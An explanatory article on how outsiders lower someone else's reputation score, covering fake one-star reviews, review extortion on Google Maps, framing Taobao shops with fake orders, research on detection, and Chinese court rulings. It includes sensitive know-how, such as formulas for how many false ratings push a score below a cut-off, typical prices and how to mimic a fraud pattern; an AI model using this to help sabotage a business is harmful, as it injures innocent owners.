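# How third parties can damage someone else's algorithmic reputation score

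## What is a reputation score, and where can an outsider influence it?

A reputation score is a number, rank or label that a system computes about a person, business or account and that others act on. In spring 2023 an umbrella shop in eastern China fell from first to second place in its category on a shopping platform, after customers placed more than 1,600 orders, demanded refunds as soon as the parcels shipped and left over a hundred bad reviews. Police traced the customers to a rival company, according to *差评潮背后的“谜底”* (2024), a report in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

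The rival's people bought, returned and reviewed products as any customer can, without breaking into the platform. Security researchers have studied this kind of sabotage since the 2000s, at first mostly on auction sites and file-sharing networks. The same weakness exists wherever a system scores someone on evidence that other people supply, including in fraud detection, credit files, search rankings and AI-written descriptions of people and firms. The target is the person, business or account whose score an attacker wants to lower.

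A reputation score can misrepresent the quality it should measure. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines trustworthiness as the objective quality that makes someone deserve trust, and trust as one party's subjective belief that another will act as expected. It defines reputation as the collective perception of trustworthiness that people draw from public information such as ratings and referrals. An attacker can change that perception without changing the quality. The first bad reviews of the umbrella shop, for example, complained of rust on an old-fashioned model that the shop did not sell.

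### From evidence to consequence

The standard breakdown of reputation systems comes from *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009), which divides them into formulation, calculation and dissemination. Formulation is the mathematical rule and the choice of inputs. The survey's simplest example adds 1 to the score for each positive rating and subtracts 1 for each negative one. Calculation is the algorithm that carries out the rule, and dissemination is how the result reaches those who want it. Users or other software then use the score to reward or penalize the target, which is when the target feels the damage.

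Amazon's scoring of its sellers is an example of the whole sequence. According to Amazon's *Order defect rate*, the company calculates the share of a seller's orders over 60 days that received negative feedback, a claim under its purchase guarantee or a credit-card chargeback. Sellers must keep that share under 1%, and Amazon may restrict the selling privileges of those who exceed it. A seller with 1,000 orders in that period reaches the limit with ten such orders, while a seller with 100 reaches it with one. Buyers initiate all three of the events that Amazon counts.

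Amazon's *Account Health Rating program policy* describes a second score, which depends on points that the company assigns to each policy violation. An account between 100 and 199 is at risk, and one at 99 or lower either qualifies for deactivation or has already been deactivated. Such cut-offs are common because people find it easier to act on a few fixed levels than on a continuous number. Losing a few points may have no effect on a seller far above a cut-off but can close the shop of one just above it. Amazon also reserves the right to deactivate an account immediately if it suspects fraud, whatever the account's rating.

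Platforms apply such penalties in bulk. The news site Sixth Tone reported in *In Judicial First, Man Imprisoned for Fake Taobao Reviews* that Alibaba, which owns the Chinese marketplace Taobao, lowered the search rankings of more than 22,000 shops in a single month and closed another 6,000 over false transactions. A sweep of that size very likely caught some honest shops. Such false positives, innocent accounts that a detector flags as bad, arise even without an attacker. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of an honest computer in a network that seems to be shirking because its connection is temporarily poor. Someone who wants to hurt a particular target tries to cause such an error deliberately.

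### Five kinds of evidence and who can create them

An attacker needs write access to an input, meaning the ability to add or alter something that the system will count. Hoffman and colleagues therefore assume that every attacker is an insider, someone with legitimate access who takes part according to the rules. Unlike passwords, reputation systems deliberately let strangers in and allow them to act until they misbehave, as described in *Reputation-based Systems* (2007) by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In a peer-to-peer network, where participants calculate and store one another's scores, a dishonest participant can also tamper with those steps. A company such as eBay calculates and stores scores itself, so outsiders can influence only the inputs.

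Ratings are the most obvious of these. Depending on the system, anyone who has completed a transaction or anyone with an account can leave one. The rater sums up an experience in a number or a few words, and the system has no direct data on the experience itself. The umbrella shop's attackers qualified to leave ratings like any customer, by ordering umbrellas.

Behaviour traces are a system's automatic records of orders, returns, clicks and network traffic. Outsiders can influence them, even though they look more objective than opinions, because every sale involves an outside buyer and the record of an order reveals little about the buyer's motive. In the umbrella case, refunds outnumbered bad reviews by more than ten to one. Traces can also lead a platform to blame the wrong party. When a Taobao shopkeeper paid for fake orders at a competitor's shop, Taobao punished the competitor.

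An attacker who uses network traffic may not even need an account. In October 2024 somebody sent port scans, which probe other people's computers for open services, and forged the return addresses so that the scans seemed to come from relays of Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' locations. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that the scans triggered automated abuse complaints to the relays' internet providers and that some relays went offline. The attacker had not compromised any relay. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a statement on the Tor Project's forum, says that the Tor community and outside analysts found the source and shut it down on 7 November, and that Tor's users noticed no effect. Hoffman and colleagues' description of the attacker as an insider is a little too narrow for this case, since the attacker only needed to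 be able to send packets.

Links to other accounts are a third input. They form a trust graph, a network that records who endorses, pays or deals with whom. Some links require both sides to agree, but an outsider can create others alone, for example by linking to a website or sending a stranger a payment. Search engines rank a page partly by how many reputable pages link to it. Sharing a host can also count as a link. ENISA warns that if an email filter scores a whole provider for one sender's conduct, the provider's other customers lose reputation too.

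Fewer people can create formal reports and records. A patent owner can file an infringement complaint, a lender can report a missed payment, and a court can enter a judgment. Each of these tends to count for more than a bad review, and a platform may act on one alone. In *Xu Xianben v. Tong Jiangang and YuhuanJinxin Plastics Co., Ltd* (2019), as summarized by China Daily, Tong Jiangang complained to Taobao about another seller's products and attached an official patent evaluation. The evaluation had concluded that the design did not qualify for a patent, but Tong reversed the conclusion before submitting it. Taobao upheld the complaint and deleted the other seller's listing. Restricting who could write the evaluation did little good because Taobao received the document from Tong.

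More people can contribute to text on the open web than to any other source, because anyone with a website or a social media account can publish a claim about a business. Search engines and AI systems may then pick it up. In 2007, ENISA listed the lack of quality control over such data ("anyone can post anything") among the weaknesses that extortionists can exploit.

Most working scores combine several of these. Services that rate email senders look at traffic volume and regularity, malformed messages, recipient complaints and hits on spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Some systems also use the output of other systems. Hoffman and colleagues mention a design called SuperTrust, in which each tier's scores become inputs to the tier above, so a false report that gets past the lowest tier can move up as a result that looks official.

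### Slandering and its neighbours

Hoffman and colleagues sort attacks on reputation systems into five classes:

- Self-promotion: the attacker falsely raises its own score.
- Whitewashing: a participant with a deservedly bad score escapes it, often by coming back under a new name.
- Slandering: the attacker reports false data in order to lower somebody else's score.
- Orchestrated attacks: a group combines several of these strategies and divides the roles among its members.
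- Denial of service: the attacker stops the system from calculating or distributing scores at all.

Other writers call slandering bad-mouthing. The 2007 version of Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's survey defined denial of service more broadly, to include pushing a victim's reputation so low that the victim could no longer use the system. The 2009 version drops that part. ENISA calls this kind of attack denial-of-reputation and describes it as a campaign to lock the victim out, often followed by a demand for money. The 2007 definition is useful because losing a selling account is closer to an outage than to an insult.

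The survey's five classes don't fit framing well. Framing means creating activity around a target so that a fraud detector mistakes the target for the cheat. For example, when a rival places real orders and makes real returns, every entry in the platform's records is accurate, but the records lead to a false conclusion. The survey's scheme would have to count this as slandering, though nobody has filed a false report.

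Whitewashing also gives slanderers an advantage. An attacker can abandon an account used only to leave bad reviews and open another, but a shop with years of history, staff and stock cannot change its name as easily. According to Wu and Konstantinidis, reputation usually builds up slowly and can suffer quickly from negative events.

One slanderer usually does little damage, particularly where the system limits how fast anyone can submit complaints. Attackers therefore need many raters, and an easy way to get them is to create Sybil identities, which are accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) treats Sybil attacks mainly as a way for users to manipulate their own reputation, but an attacker can use the same accounts to rate somebody else down. ENISA thought that a central authority might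 be able to tie each identity to one real person, but that this would be difficult in large decentralised systems.

Attackers can also gather large numbers without Sybil identities. The company behind the umbrella attacks reassigned customer-service staff who had been coaxing good reviews out of buyers to the attacks, and hired outside helpers at about 8 yuan an order. Police said the group eventually placed more than 10,000 bad-review orders against over 100 merchants. The helpers were presumably real people, so they would have passed a check that each account had a human owner. Hoffman and colleagues point out more generally that reputation systems remain vulnerable to cooperating groups even when nobody uses false identities.

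### The price of reacting quickly

How much slander it takes to hurt a target depends on how strongly the score reacts to negative evidence. Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a score that reacts strongly punishes bad conduct quickly but can be damaged with little slander, while one that reacts weakly withstands a group that gangs up on one participant but lets bad participants carry on for longer.

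To extend their plus-and-minus example, suppose a platform scores each seller as P − wN, where P is the number of positive ratings, N the number of negative ones and w the weight of a negative rating. It suspends any seller whose score drops below a threshold T, which happens once N exceeds (P − T)/w. If a seller has 500 positive ratings and the threshold is 400, the 101st complaint leads to suspension when w is 1, and the eleventh does when w is 10. Raising the weight therefore lets the platform suspend a cheat sooner, but it also lets a slanderer get an honest seller suspended with eleven false complaints instead of 101, because the formula treats deserved and false complaints alike. Changing w only improves protection against one at the expense of the other. To improve both, the platform needs to know more about where the complaints come from.

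Reputation systems differ in how they weight old and recent behaviour. CORE, a scheme for mobile networks whose devices pass on one another's traffic, gives older observations more weight, so that a sporadic lapse barely moves the score. P2PRep and TrustGuard, two designs for peer-to-peer networks, weight recent bad behaviour heavily to catch participants who build up a good record and then abuse it. Hoffman and colleagues note in the 2007 version that, without protection against false rumours, this heavy weighting lets malicious participants shut honest ones out. Where large sums change hands, even a small amount of negative feedback can badly damage someone's ability to do business.

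More information does not always show whether complaints are deserved. Hoffman and colleagues observe that if a group of accounts behaves impeccably except for slandering one target, the record may look much the same as if the target had deserved the complaints. Leaving negative evidence out of the formula would keep slander from lowering anyone's score, but honest warnings would no longer count either.

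### One score for everybody, or one for each viewer

Some systems compute a global score, a single value for each participant that everyone sees. Hoffman and colleagues call this a symmetric metric and cite PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, as an example. An attacker who lowers a global score damages the target's reputation with everyone in the system.

Other systems compute scores from each viewer's position, so two people can get different scores for the same account. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program, uses a method of this kind to decide whether a cryptographic key belongs to the person named on it. In ENISA's example, a user called Cathy records how far she trusts each acquaintance to vouch for keys. She can then set the program to accept a key if one fully trusted acquaintance or three partly trusted ones vouch for it. Strangers cannot influence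 the result unless Cathy, or someone she relies on, has decided to trust them. PGP checks who owns a key, not whether the owner is honest, but the same principle applies to reputation scores.

In Scrivener, a file-sharing design, each computer keeps its own tally of what its neighbours have supplied and consumed, so there is no overall score for a stranger to attack. This works because neighbours deal with each other repeatedly. On a large marketplace, most buyers have never dealt with most sellers, so a score based only on direct experience would usually be blank. The system therefore has to rely on what other people report.

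## How much damage can false negative ratings do?

Most marketplaces and review sites combine those reports into an average. Google Maps, for example, scores each business from 1 to 5 by averaging all its ratings. Anyone who knows the current average and the number of ratings can therefore calculate how many false ratings it would take to lower the score by a given amount.

Suppose a business has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to pull the mean down to t. The existing ratings add up to nm stars. Each false one-star rating adds one star to that total and one rating to the count, so after k of them the mean is (nm + k)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives:

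k = n(m − t)/(t − 1)

If a shop has 100 ratings with a mean of 4.6, it takes 100 × 0.6/3 = 20 false one-star ratings to lower the mean to 4.0. The number needed is proportional to the number of existing ratings, so with the same starting mean, a shop with 10 ratings would drop to 4.0 after two false ones, and a shop with 2,000 after 400. New businesses are even more vulnerable. If a business has only two fives and a four, a single one-star rating lowers its mean from 4.7 to 3.75.

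The first tenths of a star take the fewest false ratings to remove. Three false ratings bring the 100-rating shop down to 4.5, but lowering it to 3.0 takes 80. An attacker who only has to push a target below a nearby cut-off may need very few.

Recovery is much slower. A one-star rating is 3.6 below a mean of 4.6 and a five-star rating is only 0.4 above it, so the shop needs nine new five-star ratings to cancel each false one-star rating.

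| Existing ratings, mean 4.6 | False one-star ratings that lower the mean to 4.0 | New five-star ratings that restore it to 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 100 | 20 | 180 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 3,600 |

At a mean of 4.8, it takes 19 new five-star ratings to offset one false one-star rating. Provenance, a small tasting-menu restaurant in Philadelphia, fell from 4.8 to 3.9 overnight in October 2025 after receiving 39 one-star reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google review scammers target some of Philly's top restaurants* (2025). The drop implies that the restaurant had about 126 ratings before the attack, or between 110 and 145 allowing for rounding. To return to 4.8 with genuine reviews, it would have needed 741 new five-star ratings, about six times its total before the attack.

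The loss of business from such a fall is harder to estimate. Alex Tewfik, who owns Mish Mish, another of the Philadelphia restaurants under attack, told the newspaper that people looking for somewhere to eat "just see a number" and skip the lower ones. The Harvard Crimson reports an earlier finding by the economist Michael Luca that an extra star on Yelp raises a business's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Assuming that losing stars lowers revenue as much as gaining them raises it, a fall from 4.6 to 4.0 would cost the shop roughly 3 to 5 percent of its revenue. That would be an average, and a business that depends on strangers comparing scores on a map could lose much more.

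### When recent ratings count for more

The formula applies to a mean that weights every rating equally; medians and trimmed means behave differently. Many platforms don't rank businesses by a plain mean. TripAdvisor and Yelp favour recent reviews, so that a hotel that has got worse doesn't keep a high ranking because of old praise. This also helps attackers. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility* (Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas, 2016) gives the example of a hotel with 1,000 reviews and a four-star average. Bringing it down to three stars takes 500 one-star reviews, but only 50 if the platform considers just the latest 100 reviews. This assumes the 50 are added to the 100. If the platform kept strictly to the latest 100, each false review would also push out a genuine one, and 34 would be enough.

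A long history protects a target only to the extent that the platform still counts its older ratings. If those ratings no longer count, an established hotel with thousands of reviews may be about as exposed as one that opened last year.

Lappas and colleagues went on to estimate what this does to a hotel's chance of being noticed. They collected 2.3 million TripAdvisor reviews of 4,709 hotels in 17 cities and simulated attacks on them, without posting any false reviews. They defined the visibility v of a hotel h as the probability that a random user of the site considers it:

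v(h) = Σ p(q) × Pr(h | q)

In this sum, q is a set of features a traveller might ask for, such as a pool and free parking, and p(q) is the share of travellers who ask for exactly that set. Pr(h | q) is the chance that such a traveller clicks on the hotel, which depends on its position in the list after the site has removed hotels without those features. False reviews can move a hotel down the list, though they can't change its features. The researchers cite a study of hotel searches in which moving up one place raised clicks by about 10 percent on average.

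TripAdvisor keeps its ranking formula secret, so Lappas and colleagues fitted their own to the public rankings. Their formula put 91 percent of hotel pairs in the same order as the site did. They then computed the smallest number of false reviews each hotel would need to overtake each more visible competitor in its city. These could be positive reviews of the hotel, negative reviews of the competitor, or both.

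Assuming travellers look only at the top few hotels, an attacker in Los Angeles using both methods needed at most 50 false reviews in 80 percent of cases under the fitted formula. Under a plain average, the attacker needed four times as many. Even when the simulated platform filtered out half of all false reviews, 50 attempts were enough for half of the attacks.

The success of negative reviews alone depended on how far down the list travellers looked. If they looked only at the top few hotels, 1,000 false negative reviews were not enough in about 60 percent of cases. If they looked further down, negative reviews succeeded in up to 90 percent. This is because an obscure hotel gains little by pushing a competitor down into the part of the list that nobody reads.

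This measure understates the harm to the target, however, because Lappas and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the attacker ends up more visible than the target. An attack by an obscure hotel could remove most of a famous hotel's visibility and still count as a failure in the simulation. An attacker who only wants to hurt the target, or to be paid to stop, doesn't need to overtake it.

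### What rivals do to each other

It is hard to tell whether competitors post such reviews, because a good fake looks like an ordinary complaint. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two travel sites instead of trying to identify individual fakes. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Posting a false review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room and leaving a credit-card record.

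One- and two-star reviews made up 25 percent of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15 percent on Expedia. That gap alone proves little, because the sites attract different people. The researchers therefore compared the gap for hotels with and without a competitor within half a kilometre. A nearby competitor has a reason to post bad reviews, and if it does, they should be concentrated on TripAdvisor, where posting is free, making the gap wider for hotels with neighbours. If TripAdvisor's users are merely harder to please, the gap should be about the same for both groups.

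Their data covered 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities in October 2011. The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with a neighbour than for isolated hotels. It was 4.7 points wider if the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner, but only about half a point wider if it was a chain hotel with a large owner. Mayzlin and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because a false review helps one hotel but getting caught can hurt everything its owner runs. When an executive of one Irish hotel was caught soliciting good reviews, TripAdvisor removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

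For the average hotel, with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 4.7 percentage points is about six extra negative reviews, which would lower its mean rating of 3.52 by a little over a tenth of a star. This evidence suggests that ordinary rivalry does much less damage than the attack on Provenance did in one night.

The finding itself is uncertain, because the extra effect of an independent neighbour is significant only at the 10 percent level, and TripAdvisor and Expedia users might differ in some taste that happens to go with location. Mayzlin and colleagues think such a difference is unlikely, since travellers on one site would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the building next door, which guests can hardly ever tell. A hotel's neighbours also had no significant effect on its share of five-star reviews, which supports their view because a neighbour has no reason to praise a competitor.

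Yelp's software filters out reviews that look suspicious, and Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, used the filtered restaurant reviews as a stand-in for fakes. These made up about 16 percent of restaurant reviews. Restaurants received more unfavourable fakes when they faced more competition, which fits the hotel result. Restaurants with few reviews or a recent run of bad ones were more likely to cheat. Luca and Zervas checked their results against a separate list of businesses that Yelp had caught buying reviews in a sting.

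Mayzlin and colleagues never label a review as false, but their method assumes that the two sites' users have similar tastes. Luca and Zervas assume that Yelp's filter identifies fake reviews correctly. Despite these different weaknesses, both studies found more negative reviews where competitors were close, which is fairly convincing evidence that some businesses sabotage their neighbours. Neither study measured how much money the victims lost.

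### False reviews that helped the target

A recent study suggests that victims on some platforms may lose nothing at first. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied the Chinese version of Apple's App Store from November 2018 to October 2019. Their data covered every app that reached the top 1,500 at least once, a total of 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews. Apple later filtered out about 10 percent of these reviews. Using a language model and a framework based on the number and tone of the reviews, the researchers classified 86 percent of the filtered reviews, roughly five million, as manipulated.

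They then looked at how an app's sales rank changed after such reviews appeared. Doubling the number of manipulated five-star reviews went with an improvement of 11.1 percent, or 82 places, within a week. Doubling the number of manipulated one-star reviews also improved the rank, by 9.2 percent or 68 places, so anyone who posted them to hurt a competitor had helped it instead.

Gu and colleagues' explanation is that manipulated five-star reviews read much like genuine ones, while manipulated one-star reviews used noticeably different language, so shoppers could more easily recognise and disregard them. The one-star reviews still added to the app's total, and an app with more reviews is more visible. On this account, the attack publicised the app without discrediting it. Mayzlin and colleagues cite an experiment with 168 people that is consistent with this, in which online reviews made participants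 more aware of little-known hotels.

The gain lasted about a month. The effect then turned negative as Apple found and removed the reviews, and the full correction could take up to six months. The effect was also weaker for paid apps, for apps other than games and for apps from larger developers. The researchers attributed this to shoppers reading reviews more carefully when they had something to lose from a bad choice.

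The study doesn't show that false one-star reviews are generally harmless, because it covers only manipulated reviews that Apple caught. If Apple's filter and human readers pick up on the same clumsy language, the sample leaves out the convincing fakes, which are most likely to put customers off. AI may also have made fake reviews read more like genuine ones since 2019.

Publicity from false negative ratings can offset the damage only if people read the reviews and the ranking rewards the number of reviews. On Google Maps, the visible score falls whether or not anyone believes the reviews. In the formula that Lappas and colleagues fitted to TripAdvisor's rankings, one extra star in a hotel's recent average counted as much as several thousand additional reviews, so publicity could hardly make up for a lower average. Where a score triggers an automatic penalty, false ratings can do harm without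 persuading anyone. Negative feedback pushes an Amazon seller towards the 1 percent limit on defective orders even if no shopper believes it.

The consequences of a bad choice also matter. A bad free game can be deleted, but someone hiring a roofer or a moving company has more reason to choose another firm, so for such firms extra attention probably matters less than a good average. This is an inference from the weaker effect for paid apps. Gu and colleagues did not show that manipulated one-star reviews lowered the rank of any group of apps in the first week.

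### Extortion by review

Extortion can work even if false ratings don't reduce sales, as long as the owner fears that they will. On 3 July 2013 a court in Hangzhou convicted eleven men and one woman of extorting money from merchants on Taobao and other sites, according to Alibaba's own news site, as relayed by BIIA, a trade association for business-information companies. The ringleader recruited the others in online chat rooms. They ordered moderately priced goods from a merchant, then the ringleader demanded 200 to 300 yuan to withhold bad ratings. They extorted less than 3,000 yuan in total, so at most about fifteen merchants can have paid at those rates.

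Taobao said that in 2012 it intercepted more than 100,000 malicious orders and penalized 65,000 malicious buyer accounts. These figures are the company's own and cover malicious orders of every kind, but they suggest that a gang of twelve was probably not a large part of the problem.

Google Maps makes the same crime easier because a reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. In 2025 a growing number of small firms reported messages from strangers who said somebody had ordered a batch of bad reviews and offered to cancel or delete them for a fee. One sender told The New York Times that posting 20 reviews cost $100 (*Small businesses face a new threat*, reprinted in The Star, 2025). Twenty one-star reviews would lower the example shop with 100 ratings from 4.6 to 4.0. The sender denied extortion and claimed to be giving businesses the chance to outbid a client.

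Natalia Piper, a building contractor in Los Angeles, paid $150 to one such person and then $100 to another. Weeks later ten more false reviews appeared, probably because paying had marked her as someone who would pay again. Her score fell from 5.0 to 3.6, and she said that the calls stopped while the reviews were up. A drop that large takes seven one-star reviews for every thirteen five-star reviews. She didn't pay a third time, and Google eventually removed the reviews after she reported them.

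Most of the firms in that report were movers, roofers, repair services and the like. Nick Betourney, who runs a moving company in Georgia and received the same threat, thought the scammers chose service businesses because they get fewer reviews than a restaurant or a big store. The formula supports this, since false ratings lower a score more when there are fewer real ones. But moderately well-known businesses aren't safe either. Provenance probably had more than 100 ratings, and its score still fell by nine-tenths of a star.

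The extortionist who wrote to the Philadelphia restaurants asked for $250. Provenance's chef said he did not pay. Google removed 11 of the 39 false reviews over the following weekend, and the restaurant's score rose to 4.3. By the formula, those removals alone would have raised it only to about 4.1, so new favourable ratings or further removals must also have contributed. At Mish Mish, where the score had fallen from 4.5 to 3.8 in a night, more than 85 customers answered the owner's appeal with five-star reviews and raised it to 4.3.

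Google removed the remaining fake reviews hours after the newspaper's story appeared. Provenance's rating returned to 4.8 after more than five days, according to a follow-up in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Because Google averages only the reviews it currently publishes, deleting the fakes fully restores the score, but it doesn't recover any business lost while the rating was down.

Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who tracks fake reviews, identified more than 150 targets around the world. One account that attacked Piper's firm also posted false reviews of more than 30 other businesses, including a locksmith in Switzerland. Dean argued that Google should easily spot such a pattern. Few real customers would hire both a contractor in Los Angeles and a locksmith in Switzerland within a few weeks and leave angry reviews of both.

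In November 2025 Google introduced a form for businesses to report this kind of extortion (The Hacker News, 2025), but the practice continued. In January 2026 The Washington Times (2026) described a Californian in financial services who found reviews accusing her by name of incidents with customers who did not exist. A few days later she received a message from a Pakistani number. In April Google announced that its systems could now recognise the scam's patterns and stop many of the posts before they went live. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) adds that if false reviews suddenly surge, Google will remove them, pause new reviews, alert the owner and post a notice explaining the pause.

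A pause limits k, the number of false ratings in the formula. How much this helps depends on how many get through first. Provenance lost most of its 0.9 stars to the first 25 or so reviews, and a firm with ten ratings could lose as much to three or four. Google's announcement gives no figures for extortion, so it doesn't show how quickly the new system reacts. A pause would also block reviews from loyal customers like those who came to Mish Mish's aid, although these would matter less if Google removed the fakes promptly.

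### How common are false reviews?

Google says it blocked or removed 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion, which would mean it rejected a little over a fifth of the total. But the 292 million includes every kind of review that broke its rules, and Google doesn't say how many were attempts to hurt a business.

All such figures also depend on what the platform detected. If a filter flags a share f of all reviews, a proportion p of the flagged reviews are false, and the filter catches a proportion r of all false reviews, then the true share of false reviews is f × p/r. For Yelp, f was 16 percent. With the same 16 percent flagged, the true share would be about 29 percent if nine in ten flagged reviews were false and the filter caught half of all false reviews, but 10 percent if only half the flagged reviews were false and the filter caught four-fifths of all false reviews.

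A platform can estimate p by checking a sample of what it flagged, but it can't estimate r this way because it doesn't know which fakes it missed. Lappas and colleagues point out that the only sure method would be to attack the site and count how many fakes get through. They ruled this out because it would break the site's rules.

Filters' errors may differ between good and bad reviews, which makes it hard to say what share of fakes are attacks. Lappas and colleagues examined about 15,000 hotel reviews that Yelp had filtered out and found that 56 percent were positive and 29 percent negative. If false negative reviews are easier to recognise, as they were in the App Store, filters will catch more of them and the true share of attacks will be lower than 29 percent. But attackers who buy the product first, as those who targeted the umbrella shop did, may evade filters more often because each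 review follows a genuine purchase. It is unknown whether the true share is above or below 29 percent.

Mayzlin and colleagues avoided the filter problem, but their method measures only differences between hotels. If extortionists or bored strangers had posted ten false reviews about every hotel in the sample, the gap between hotels with and without neighbours would have been the same. They say they can't identify the baseline level of manipulation.

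The damage is also hard to measure by counting victims. *Review Extortion*, from the trade publication Near Media, tracked complaints on Google's forum for business owners and found threats going back to 2021, with a steep rise beginning in March 2025. It notes that only a very small percentage of small businesses ever post there. Victims who pay are probably the least visible, because if the extortionist keeps the bargain, the false reviews disappear, along with most of the evidence. In schemes like the one in Hangzhou, a merchant who paid in time never received a bad rating, so the platform's records would show an ordinary sale.

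## Can an attacker make a fraud detector punish the target?

A rival can also get a shop on a marketplace punished by placing suspicious orders with it. Dishonest shops pay people to place fake orders, which raise their sales figures and their place in search results, so marketplaces look for such orders and punish the shops that receive them. This kind of framing worked on Taobao in 2014 and led to criminal convictions.

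### How a platform comes to blame the wrong party

Sellers and journalists call placing fake orders "brushing." According to Macau Daily Times, a brusher has to make the purchase look real to the site and hide the movement of money behind it, and the brushing company then pays the fake buyer. Sixth Tone described one such company, which supplied teams of buyers who ordered empty packages and left good reviews. Its founder, Li, started it in February 2013 and had made more than 900,000 yuan by June 2014. A Hangzhou court later sentenced him to five years and nine months in prison.

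To catch brushing, a platform can compare the records of shops known to have bought fake orders with those of other shops and look for differences, such as a burst of orders far above a shop's normal level. It then searches all its shops for the same pattern and lowers the search rank of those that match, or closes them. An outsider who knows roughly what the pattern looks like can reproduce it at someone else's shop.

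An attacker can frame a shop because the detector identifies who benefits from an activity, and the platform assumes that the same party arranged it. At best, the platform's software can establish that the orders were fake and that the shop stood to gain from them. It can't establish who commissioned them if the fake buyers are paid outside the platform.

That assumption is usually right. In a ride-hailing case that China's top prosecutors published as guidance, the four people who invented ride requests also collected the subsidies that the company paid for each order. Brushing was also very common when Taobao's detector made its mistake. Sixth Tone reports that more than 680 companies and 500 chat groups took part in it in 2014. With so many shops paying for fake orders, a platform that always blamed the shop would rarely have been wrong.

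A detector that is rarely wrong can still be easy to use against a chosen target. Suppose a marketplace has a million shops, and 20,000 of them buy fake orders for themselves. Rivals frame another 200 shops by placing fake orders there in the same pattern. The table compares two detectors using these invented figures.

| | Weaker detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a shop with the pattern | 90% | 99% |
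| Chance of flagging a shop without it | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Cheating shops flagged | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| Honest shops flagged by accident | 980 | 98 |
| Framed shops flagged | 180 | 198 |

About 98.5 percent of the shops that the better detector flags had cheated, compared with 94 percent for the weaker one. But the better detector also flags more of the framed shops, because their order records look like the cheats'. An honest shop that nobody attacks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flagged, while a framed shop has a 99 in 100 chance. A platform's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to a shop's risk once a rival has targeted it.

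Heavier penalties also help the framer. Let L be the profit that a shop loses when the platform punishes it, and d the chance that the platform flags a shop with the pattern. A shop that is thinking of buying fake orders has to reckon with an expected loss of dL, so raising L puts some shops off. Liu Shenglong, who sold musical instruments on Taobao, told Sixth Tone that he had considered brushing but thought it too risky. Now suppose that a rival places n fake orders at a cost of c each, and picks up a share a of the profit that the target loses. The rival's expected gain is:

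a × d × L − n × c

Raising L increases this too. If the platform ignored fake orders without punishing anyone, the rival would gain nothing, but shops like Liu's would have no penalty to fear. The platform also cannot take a shop's word that somebody else placed the orders, since every shop caught brushing would then make the same claim.

### The Taobao convictions

Dong Zhichao, who ran a shop on Taobao, hired Xie Wenhao to place about 1,500 orders with a competing shop. The orders were returned almost immediately, according to *对首例淘宝刷单入刑案的解释学浅探* (Wang Qiang, 2017), a commentary by a lawyer and former prosecutor. Taobao decided that the competitor had been faking its own sales and lowered its position in search results. Sixth Tone puts the estimated loss at 159,000 yuan. Taobao correctly identified the sales as fake but punished the shop that Dong was trying to hurt.

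Dong's competitor lost about 106 yuan per order. Dong's own costs are harder to establish. At the 8 yuan an order that the umbrella shop's attackers paid nine years later, the orders would have cost him about 12,000 yuan. He would have covered that by winning about 8 percent of what his competitor lost.

A court convicted both men of sabotaging production and operation. Chinese media described this as the country's first criminal case over malicious fake orders on Taobao, and lawyers have argued about it since. Article 276 of the Criminal Law applies to anyone who, out of revenge or for some other personal motive, destroys machinery, cruelly injures farm animals or sabotages production "by other methods". Fake orders could only fall under "other methods", so the conviction depended on that phrase.

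Wang Qiang thinks that the court probably convicted by analogy, which Chinese criminal law forbids. A court may read the words of an offence broadly, but it may not punish an act they don't cover because it resembles one they do. He admits that lawyers have no agreed test for telling broad reading from analogy, but he applies three common ones. The first is the text, and he finds that a reading limited to physical destruction fits it well, while one that includes fake orders fits it less well. The second is whether people could have foreseen the result. The prosecutors reportedly met with experts several times before concluding that the conduct was a crime, so he doubts that an ordinary shopkeeper could have known. The third is the order of the reasoning, and he suspects that the authorities first decided that fake orders were harmful and then looked for an offence that came close.

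The umbrella case strengthens the point about foresight. 浙江法治报 reported that when police arrested a suspect, years after the Taobao verdict, some people at the company still thought they had been engaging in ordinary business competition.

*刑法“创造性解释”的司法现状与控制路径* (2023), by Tsinghua University law professor Zhou Guangquan, reaches a similar conclusion about malicious fake orders in general. Zhou applies the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. The listed items, machinery and farm animals, are both means of production, so he limits the offence to damaging means of production. He cites a 2018 appeal ruling from Jinhua, in Zhejiang province, as an example of courts going further. He says these courts reason backwards from the damage to the victim's commercial reputation to the offence.

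Wang Huawei of Peking University takes the opposite view in *Understanding and application of crime of sabotaging production and operation* (2020). He argues that the offence protects the income a business can expect from operating normally as well as the value of its equipment, and that it covers businesses run online. He accepts the rule about lists but thinks the decisive element is the sabotage of production, which need not involve physical damage or violence.

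Zhou and Wang Huawei disagree about what the article's "other methods" must have in common with wrecking a machine. Zhou looks for a similar kind of act, and Wang for a similar effect on the business. Zhou's reading is closer to the wording, since a legislator who cared only about the effect had little reason to mention farm animals. But if Zhou is right, someone who wipes out a competitor's income by framing that competitor may have committed no crime under this article.

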